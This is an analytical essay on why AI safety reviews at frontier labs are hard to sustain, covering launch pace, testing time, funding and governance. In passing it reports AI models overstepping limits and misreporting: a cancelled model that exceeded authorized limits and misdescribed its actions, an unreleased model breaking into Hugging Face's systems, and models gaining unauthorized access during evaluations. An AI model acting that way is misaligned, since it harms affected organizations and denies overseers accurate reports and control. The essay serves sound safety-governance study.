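The eight participants can't even assume they will be able to measure how a product behaves. One participant's team couldn't get test access to a version that matched the one customers used, so it had to write programs to collect the product's answers from outside. A safety tester with the wrong version might approve a different model from the one being released.

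### Three arguments that worked

Ethics staff had three main ways to get a product team to change something, and the most effective was regulation. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer said the law required a change, this would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Existing or expected laws led some companies to create whole teams to document their models or make their advertising fairer.

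The second argument was product quality. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is harder to sell, so a product team may fix these problems without caring about ethics. The third was crisis. During an election or after bad publicity, companies gave ethics staff unusual freedom to change their systems. During one tense period, an engineer built an emergency tool for handling sensitive content, and it led to a broader project that continued afterwards.

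Crisis had also been a major reason for action in 2019. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed most often said their organizations acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Some interviewees raised the threat of press coverage themselves, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem.

These arguments worked because they appealed to interests that product teams and executives already had. Concerns that matched none of those interests were usually dropped. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously harm the product's results.

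Each argument also narrowed the work of the people who used it. One participant had worked on making systems easier for users to understand until the team moved to legal compliance, and said the team now served the company instead of the people who used its products. An engineer wanted to improve local community content on a social media platform, but the product team objected that there was too little of it to affect the team's main targets. The company already knew about some generative AI problems that made the news after a launch, but hadn't made fixing them a priority.

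Ethics staff sometimes decided against making a request because they expected a refusal. An executive who looked only at how often product teams accepted their recommendations might therefore see no problem.

Relying on crises also limits what companies learn from one another. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who led ethics work at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. They point out that companies talk about public failures but rarely about products they decided not to launch, so they copy one another's responses to the same few scandals and share the same blind spots. The researchers call this "blinkered isomorphism", after DiMaggio and Powell's idea that organizations in a field grow alike.

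### Whether catastrophic risk fits

Regulation is now the best fit of the three. In 2023, most ethics staff had to appeal to general laws on privacy and civil rights, or to AI laws that might come later. Frontier labs already must follow Californian and European rules on catastrophic risk, so the eight can ask a lawyer to tell the product manager that a test is compulsory. But they would face the same narrowing, because once a lab treats safety as compliance, its staff may struggle to get time for a danger the law doesn't mention.

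Framing safety as product quality works well for some risks. If an AI agent deletes files that a customer told it to leave alone, it is a bad product and also a small example of a system escaping its user's control, so the customer and the safety team want the same fix.

The argument mostly fails for biological weapons. A model that could help a terrorist might please every paying customer, and a filter that blocks such help may annoy honest biologists. Product teams also judge the importance of a quality problem by how many users it affects, but one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

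Crisis seems the worst fit, since the review is meant to prevent the crisis that would prove it necessary. But a capability test can provide an early substitute, as Astra's did when the result meant OpenAI had to add safeguards before releasing the model. AI ethics staff usually had to wait for an election or a scandal to get that much attention.

That obligation came from OpenAI's framework, so the eight should get their lab to agree on how it will respond to the results before they run a test, while nobody yet knows which launch the agreement will delay.

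People can get used to frightening test results. Metcalf and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which found that NASA's engineers and managers had developed procedures that let them carry on as normal despite repeated signs of danger. A lab that releases several models after worrying test results, and sees no harm, could begin to treat such results as a normal part of preparing for launch.

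At a lab whose leaders say in public that AI could cause a catastrophe, the eight can also try the moral argument that Kate thought it wiser to avoid. But many companies with ethics staff had also published principles, and the staff still lacked authority over products. The moral argument will probably work best when a law or a written threshold backs it.

### From ethics staff to safety teams

A safety team at a frontier lab may have technical standing that many ethics staff lacked. At the companies Metcalf and colleagues studied, people sometimes treated engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it. It is harder for a product manager to dismiss a safety researcher who has trained large models and can demonstrate the dangerous behaviour.

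Technical standing doesn't bring authority, however. Most of the people in *Owning Ethics* had strong backgrounds in computer science, and they still felt pressure to avoid anything that would hurt profits. Nine of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were engineers, and the person who was told that the findings didn't matter was an applied scientist. Technical skill probably helps staff prove that a problem exists more than it helps them delay a launch.

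Trust in a skilled evaluator can make a review more fragile. Metcalf and colleagues describe a belief in Silicon Valley that talented people can handle any task, including ethical judgment. A lab that holds this belief may see no need for a formal procedure as long as it trusts its best evaluator.

The gap between measurement and mitigation is the finding most likely to apply to safety teams at frontier labs. It arises because one team does the measuring and another controls the launch. A safety team without a product is in the same position, however much its members know about machine learning. The interviews can't be used to check this prediction because the participants' companies are anonymous, and it is unclear whether any of them were building frontier models.

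More recent research suggests that the organizational problems persist. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who do red teaming, which means attacking an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The eight's testers would do similar work. The researchers found that resistance and inertia in the various organizations where the red teamers worked made their work less effective. They recommend red teaming throughout a system's development, which would also let testers raise a problem before an approaching launch date makes it harder to fix.

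The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published up to August 2025. The review found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, and that companies had adopted more tools and guidelines, but that staff still often lacked training and support from their organizations. The shift from volunteers in 2019 to formal reviews in 2023 therefore seems to be part of a wider trend, as does the weak position of the people running those reviews.

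Interviews were the main method in 106 of those studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues call for more research that follows organizations over time. For a release review, that would mean returning to the same lab after the people who set up the review had left and asking the new product managers what happens when the officer rejects a release.

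## Frequent launches and the time a review needs

AI ethics staff met the most resistance when a recommendation threatened a launch date, and a frontier lab releases a new model every few weeks or months. The research on hospitals and accounting firms gives little guidance on this problem because their schedules are so different. Surgical residents hand over patients every evening, and an accounting firm may change its form of organization once in a generation.

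Frequent launches might help the eight, because people learn a routine by repeating it and should stop arguing about the sign-off sooner. But each launch is also another occasion to shorten the tests, change the model after testing, or ask the officer for an exception. If this second effect is stronger, the eight will be too optimistic if they rely on a theory based on slower organizations.

### Repetition and exceptions

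Suppose there is a 10% chance at each launch that someone persuades the lab to skip the sign-off. The chance of no exceptions is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, over two launches and 0.9¹², or about 28%, over twelve. To have a 90% chance of no exceptions in twelve launches, the lab would have to keep the risk below 0.9% per launch.

These figures are illustrative and assume that one launch has no effect on the next. That assumption would fail if repetition builds habit. If each launch without an exception halved the chance of an exception at the next, the chance of twelve launches without any would be 81%, the same as for two launches at a constant 10%. But an exception can also set a precedent. If the first one raised the chance at every later launch to 30%, the lab could expect about 2.2 exceptions in twelve launches instead of 1.2.

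So the number of launches matters less than whether exceptions become rarer. To measure that, the eight need a list of every launch that went ahead without a full review, with the reason and the name of the person who allowed it.

I would expect habit to form slowly, because launches are frequent for a review but rare for a routine.

At Advent, residents could practise the new handover every evening, and settling the dispute over the night team still took ten and a half months. A lab that launches every eight weeks can practise its sign-off six or seven times a year. The testers and the officer take part every time, but a product manager may launch only one model in that year, so the sign-off will still be new to her.

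Some changes may take years no matter how often people practise. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), an essay on the management problems of AI safety, cites an Iowa healthcare provider with five hospitals that reported reducing its rate of serious safety events over eight years, though the essay also expresses doubt about such figures. If a lab also needed eight years, it would go through about fifty launches in that time.

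Frequent launches make a refusal less disruptive, and this advantage doesn't depend on habit. If a lab releases one model a year, a refusal may leave customers with the old one for months. If the next model is due in eight weeks, the product team can put its improvements into that one.

OpenAI's recent behaviour fits this argument. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model stayed within authorized limits and described its own actions accurately (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

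The cancellation is good evidence that a lab can launch quickly and still hold a model back. It is weaker evidence that a safety officer could have forced the decision. The product team may have had its own reasons to agree, since a model that ignores instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product.

### How often labs launch, and how long they test

An eight-week interval is realistic. These are the main releases from OpenAI and Anthropic between May and December 2025:

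| Lab | Model | Release date | Days since the lab's previous model listed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 55 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October | 16 |
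| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 40 |

Anthropic's average interval was under seven weeks. Google's depends on what counts as a launch. Almost eight months passed between its preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and Gemini 3 Pro in November, but in between Google updated the preview twice and then made the model generally available. The 2.5 Pro releases could count as one launch or four, and a lab with a demanding review has a reason to count them as one. The 2023 essay describes the same temptation in biology. A former laboratory worker told its author that the leaders of biology laboratories try to get their work classified in the lowest safety category they can argue for.

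There is much less public evidence on testing times. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

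OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run overnight. But when a model scores high on those tests, the lab also needs slower evidence, and more capable models will score high more often. A lab that shortens its reviews as its models improve therefore leaves less time for slower evidence while needing it more often.

In the same report, former employees complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model, called a checkpoint, instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the checkpoints were basically identical to the final models. That may be true, but someone has to check it for each release, and a launch date makes it tempting to skip that check.

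### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and criticized the company's pace in an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

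He was well placed to judge. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he was responsible for the safety reports on twelve launches in three and a half years, an average of one every three and a half months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he had also led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*.

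Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its protections in response. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

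A defender of iterative deployment could answer that users find faults no tester would have thought of, so a lab may learn more safely from frequent small releases than from rare large ones. This argument is good when the faults do limited damage and the lab can correct them. It doesn't work for a model that helps someone release a virus, because the lab can't undo that harm.

OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Those steps may help, but Robinson thought the problem was the culture more than any missing rule. If he is right, launching less often won't be enough, because staff who treat the review as an obstacle will still do so with two launches a year instead of six.

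His departure is also an example of the first test of whether a practice has lasted, since the framework and the reports now have to continue without him. The result will be hard to interpret because OpenAI had started rewriting the framework before he left.

### A six-week review every eight weeks

Suppose the eight people need six weeks to test a finished model, and the lab launches every eight weeks. If the same people do every review, they have two weeks between reviews to write up their results and improve their tests.

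If the tests find a serious fault, the researchers need a week to correct it, and the team then has to repeat the tests because the correction may have changed the model in other ways. This takes thirteen weeks in total, so the team finishes five weeks after the next model was due. If one review in three needs a full repeat, the team averages eight weeks of work for each eight-week interval, which leaves no time to make up any further delay.

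In practice, the lab wouldn't let the queue grow. A manager would ask the testers to repeat only the tests that seemed relevant, or to start on the next model before its training had finished. Either may be sensible in a particular case, but over a year the review could shrink from six weeks to three without anyone deciding that three was enough, which is another example of drift.

The launch interval doesn't strictly limit the length of the review, though. A lab with two testing teams could start a six-week review every eight weeks and finish each one. It could even run overlapping twenty-week reviews if it hired enough testers. But each finished model would still have to wait six or twenty weeks while rivals released theirs.

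The eight are therefore asking the lab for more testers and for a wait before launch, and it may grant one without the other. A rich lab can easily pay for more testers. Waiting reduces the lab's lead, and hiring can shorten the wait only so far, because some evidence takes time to collect however many people work on it. For example, if an outside specialist needs three weeks to learn whether a model can guide a laboratory procedure, hiring two more specialists won't cut that to one week.

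### Microsoft's security reviews

Microsoft faced a similar problem with software security. In January 2002, after a series of damaging attacks on its products, Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. The Windows division then stopped ordinary development while more than 8,000 people took security training and searched their code for weaknesses. Microsoft had planned to halt development for about a month, but the halt lasted about two.

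A halt of this kind depends on a leader's order. Microsoft made security work routine in 2004 by requiring most of its important products to follow its Security Development Lifecycle. The lifecycle required security work at every stage, from design through responding to attacks after release, and included a final security review.

That review closely resembles the sign-off. A security adviser from outside the product team checked whether the team had met the requirements. The product could pass, or pass with exceptions that the team agreed to fix later. If the adviser and the team couldn't agree, the adviser couldn't approve the release. The team then had to fix the problem or take the dispute to senior executives, who could overrule the adviser only by making a decision under their own names.

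The first version of the process suited products that took years to build. In its early guidance, Microsoft placed the final review two to six months before the software was complete and expected few other changes after the review began. A team that updated a website every two weeks couldn't follow that schedule.

Around 2009, Microsoft published a version for such teams that divided the requirements by how often a team had to meet them. The team had to do the most important tasks, such as analysing how attackers might misuse a new feature, in every cycle, and some others only once, near the start of the project. The remaining tasks were split into three groups. In each cycle, the team had to complete at least one task from each group, and it could not leave any task for more than six months. A short review at the end of each cycle checked that nothing was overdue.

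The eight could copy much of this. Every model would go through the automated tests and a check that its safeguards were running. Specialists would study one kind of risk in depth at a time, and the lab would appoint the officer and her deputy once. The officer could then make a decision every eight weeks without waiting six weeks for new evidence each time.

The six-month limit is harder to copy. A new website feature usually affects a small part of the code, and engineers can see which part, but a new training run can change everything a model does. A specialist's four-month-old finding about biological weapons may therefore not hold for the next model. The lab would need to repeat a deep test whenever the automated results rose by more than an agreed amount, even if six months hadn't passed.

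Microsoft also had an advantage in persuading its staff because attackers constantly exploited weaknesses in its products. Engineers could see that the danger was real and track whether the number of weaknesses was falling. A lab that tests for catastrophic risks hopes never to get that kind of feedback.

Microsoft kept the lifecycle after Gates left, but not the priority he had given to security. In 2024, a US government board that had investigated an intrusion into the company's email service cited Gates's 2002 instruction and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. A review can thus survive for two decades and adapt to faster releases while the organization gives less priority to the review's purpose.

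### When a rival launches first

Competitors' launches can also shorten a review. If two rivals each launch every eight weeks, the team should expect one or two rival launches during a six-week review. Each launch gives the product manager a new reason to ask whether the remaining tests are necessary.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The number and positions of the signatories make the statement strong evidence that people inside the labs feel this pressure, but it doesn't show how often the pressure changes a decision.

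Some safety frameworks explicitly allow a lab to adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may do so if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

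The argument for this clause is that OpenAI's refusal protects few people once a criminal can get the same dangerous help from a careless rival's model. The argument against it is that every lab can reason in the same way. A lab can meet the condition on protection by keeping its safeguards slightly better than the worst competitor's, even if that competitor has almost none. The main constraint is then the condition about overall risk, and the lab itself judges whether it has met that condition.

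Anthropic's old commitment to act regardless of rivals was less absolute than it seemed, because its policy had a similar exception before the February 2026 rewrite. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

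Version 3.0 moved this reasoning from a footnote into the structure of the policy. The change weakened the promise, but it also made the exception easier to see. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust now have to approve its use, so an employee who wants to object at least knows which decision to object to.

Competition doesn't have to weaken safeguards. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which labs copy one another's good practices to attract staff. He says he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy. Such copying probably favours practices that outsiders can easily see, such as publishing risk reports, over those they can't, such as allowing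 six weeks for testing.

If the lab shortens a review because of a rival's launch, the safest arrangement for the eight is for the shorter review to apply to that model only. The full review should return for the next model without anyone having to argue for it.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In a second essay, he announced that Anthropic had chosen to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026) covered the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

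Amodei wrote that the company was pausing pretraining for six weeks because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the pause. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

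In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research, which can still produce improvements for the delayed run.

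The six weeks could still have been useful. The forecast is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, whereas reviewers need time to examine and protect a particular model. Six weeks is enough to find a weakness in the security around the weights, even if the rest of the industry hardly slows down. The delay also counts as a real sacrifice, which is the fourth test of whether a practice has become established. But the decision applied to one model and doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay the next one.

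Anthropic's other new measure is closer to a routine. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses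 use the same forecasting group's model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

Critics found the offer inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop rather than slow down a little. If he is right about the danger, a waiting period of a few weeks will not be enough.

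A six-week safety review would be only a third complete when a 14-day wait ended, but it would fit into a 60-day wait with 18 days to spare. In either case, the wait ends on a set date whether or not anyone has examined the model, and it covers only one kind of use. The eight could turn the wait into a review by asking the lab to extend it until the officer signs.

A fixed wait still has an advantage over a review, because nobody can shorten it by claiming that the tests have gone well. If Anthropic applies the wait to every model that advances the frontier, its researchers may plan around it like any other delay. The weak point is the decision about which models qualify, because Anthropic can start using a model that narrowly fails to qualify without waiting.

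### Models at work before launch

A longer review before public release may not reduce the risk of using a model inside the lab. If employees start using the model on the day its training ends, and the officer does not decide whether it is safe until six weeks later, the model may have written code for its successor by then.

Some accidents happen even earlier, during testing. Constantin reports two cases. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wasn't monitoring it because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly.

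Both labs were still testing their models when the incidents happened, so a sign-off before public release, or before employees start using the model in their work, couldn't have prevented either one. The eight's own tests therefore need a check too. Before a tester gives a model tools for hacking, someone should confirm that the sandbox is closed and the monitoring is on.

OpenAI responded by moving some safeguards earlier. It made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned training run on hold. These measures don't depend on a launch date, so product managers have less reason to fight them. Researchers may still object to the delay and extra computing.

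Earlier checks could also ease the shortage of time. If the eight test for dangerous capabilities before employees get access, they can give the officer most of the evidence weeks before the public launch and spend the remaining time on protections against misuse by customers. They would have to repeat some tests on the final version, but would already know which results were close to a threshold.

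Checks inside the lab would also be more frequent than launches, because researchers produce many versions of a model that customers never see. A five-minute check that an engineer runs every week, before she gives a new version access to tools, is more likely to become a habit than a six-week review that she sees once a year. People will probably still argue about the officer's decision on each launch, so the lab will have to protect the time for it in writing.

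## Who pays for the safety team

The eight have to ask their lab for the time to do a review. They also depend on it for most of the "sufficient resources" that DiMaggio says institutional entrepreneurs need, including staff, computing power and the formal authority to hold a launch. Their own resources are scarce expertise, a reputation outside the lab and the ability to quit.

### Resource dependence

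Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the standard theory of this kind of dependence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). No organization can produce everything it needs, and whoever supplies the rest gains power over it. A supplier has more power if the organization badly needs the resource and can't easily get it elsewhere, and if the supplier is free to decide who gets it.

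In a 1974 study of the University of Illinois, Salancik and Pfeffer found that departments with more outside grants had more power. Powerful departments then got more of the university's own budget than their teaching load would explain.

By this reasoning, the eight depend on their lab more for their work than for their pay. A good tester can earn a similar salary at a competitor, but nobody else can give her access to the lab's unreleased model, and few others could supply the chips to test it thoroughly. The lab also depends on her if it can't release the model without her results.

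### The objection

The theory of institutional entrepreneurship may therefore fit safety teams badly, for a reason that takes four steps:

1. A safety team has no product, so its salaries and computing power come from the lab's revenue and investment.
2. That revenue and investment depend partly on the lab releasing better models soon.
3. A review that works will sometimes delay a release.
4. The team's success therefore costs money to the people who set its budget, and they can cut it.

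If all four are true, the eight depend for their resources on the people whose authority the sign-off would limit. The institutional entrepreneurs in the best-known studies were more independent. The Canadian accounting firms paid for their own experiment. Roberts and Turner's council took money from drug companies, but no single funder could close it.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they also apply to many people who check a company from inside. A company's auditors can reject a salesman's expenses even though his sales help pay their wages. This works when the salesman can't cut the auditors' budget, and at many public companies a board committee has a say in hiring and firing the chief internal auditor. The fourth step is therefore the one to test at the labs, by finding out who can cut the safety team's resources and whether that person also wants the launch.

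### Twenty per cent of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". But half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received this computing power. Quartz, summarizing Fortune's report, wrote that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs, the chips used to train and run models. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

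The two percentages are hard to compare because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100,000 chips, which would entitle the team to 20,000. Once the company had 200,000 chips, the team's share would be only 10% of the total. But 2% would have been enough only if OpenAI had reached a million chips within the ten months the team existed. OpenAI might also have planned to deliver most of the computing power in later years. The promise had no schedule, so nobody could prove in the first year that the company had broken it.

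Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that the team had lacked resources and a say in the company's work, as Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. The case that the team lacked resources is strong, though the exact share it received is uncertain.

This fits the objection only in part. Superalignment did long-term research and did not review releases, so OpenAI's leaders weren't punishing it for delaying a launch. More likely, it lost a competition for scarce chips to teams that could point to customers or the next model. That explanation is more worrying for the eight, because even an executive who admires their work could give their chips to someone else every week.

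Because OpenAI worded its promise loosely, the eight should ask for a fixed number of chip-hours for each new model, reserved before the model's training ends. They should also ask for a rule that anyone who reassigns those hours must tell the board.

### Four days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear legal authority to fire him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Investors also pressured the board. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

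The board had formal control of OpenAI and could dismiss Altman, but it needed the staff to run the company, and Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere else to work. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power.

Employees had money at stake too. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt while Altman was out. Many also admired him or thought the board had explained itself badly. Even Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter. We can't tell from the signatures how much each motive mattered.

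The crisis is weak evidence that money beats safety, though people often cite it as proof. An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, and the board wasn't trying to stop a release. The crisis is better evidence that formal authority can fail when the people who do the work reject how it is used. If the eight's officer refused to sign and gave no reasons, engineers could threaten to quit over the blocked launch. Her position would be much stronger if she had shown them the test results first.

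### When quitting is a threat

The eight can also threaten to quit, but they work at a lab with perhaps thousands of employees, and their leverage depends on what would stop if they left. A launch may slip if an engineer who trains the model resigns, but it may come sooner if a tester resigns and no rule requires her test.

By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). By leaving, they embarrassed the company and warned outsiders, but they could no longer argue with product managers or see test results.

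Researchers with scarce skills have more bargaining power before they resign than after, and the most before they join. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks of resigning, so he had alternatives. A candidate with offers from three labs can ask each one whether its safety officer can refuse a release, which is how Amodei's "Race to the Top" is supposed to work. This puts real pressure on labs, but a lab can often satisfy one researcher with a bigger team or a better title, without changing its release procedure.

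Owning shares complicates the threat to quit. A tester with most of her savings in the lab's stock could lose money if a refusal lowers the price, and if she resigns she may forfeit shares she hasn't yet earned. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents also let the company cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they wouldn't promise never to criticize it. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it had never used them.

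Shares that employees can easily sell have the opposite effect, since someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign. Anthropic's stock market listing may therefore make some of its testers more independent, while everyone who keeps their shares is reminded every day of what investors expect from the next model.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, mainly to get more funding. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that being a nonprofit had made it hard to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and the power to appoint and remove every director.

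The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, and they used that position to obtain 20 concessions, as counted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Pfeffer and Salancik would have expected this, because OpenAI badly needed the two officials' consent and could not get it from anyone else.

One concession addresses the objection directly by requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also places the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

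Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Under the terms in the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two foundation directors, including the chair, must stay off the company's board starting one year after the restructuring.

This is much more protection than a safety team could negotiate for itself, but critics doubt that the foundation will use it. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that many directors sit on both boards, and said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also owns a quarter of the company, so a delay that lowers OpenAI's value leaves the foundation with less to spend on its charitable work. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's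 control was "illusory" and that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally asked the company to delay models. These were requests, which are weaker than orders.

The committee can't judge a model without good test results, and it has to get most of them from the company, so the eight have something to offer. If they could send their results straight to such a committee, without an executive editing them, they would have an ally with the authority to hold a launch. They should also ask that any cut to their budget require the committee's approval, because the committee will rarely stop a release if the testers have been moved to other work.

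### Votes and money at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders took the threat to quit to its extreme by leaving OpenAI and starting a competitor. That freed them from their employer, but they needed billions of dollars from investors, which they raised while keeping most of the votes. Anthropic describes this arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States.

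| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of those votes |
| Other employees | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

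A funder can have power over a lab without having voting rights. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, but $30 billion of it depended on the company reaching certain milestones (Nolan, 2026). If any milestone involves sales or new models, delaying a release could also delay the money.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* notes that the listing makes the company less reliant on Google and Amazon. Many small shareholders, none of whom can threaten to withhold the next payment, have replaced a few large funders. Although these shareholders can sell their shares, they can't vote out a chief executive who delays a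 launch.

The trust is the body most clearly separated from the money, because Anthropic designed it to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. It elects four of the seven directors, but in practice has sometimes lacked that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that in October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

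The trustees also have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence a release mainly through the directors they choose. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and another runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He also concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule it if they have the employees' support.

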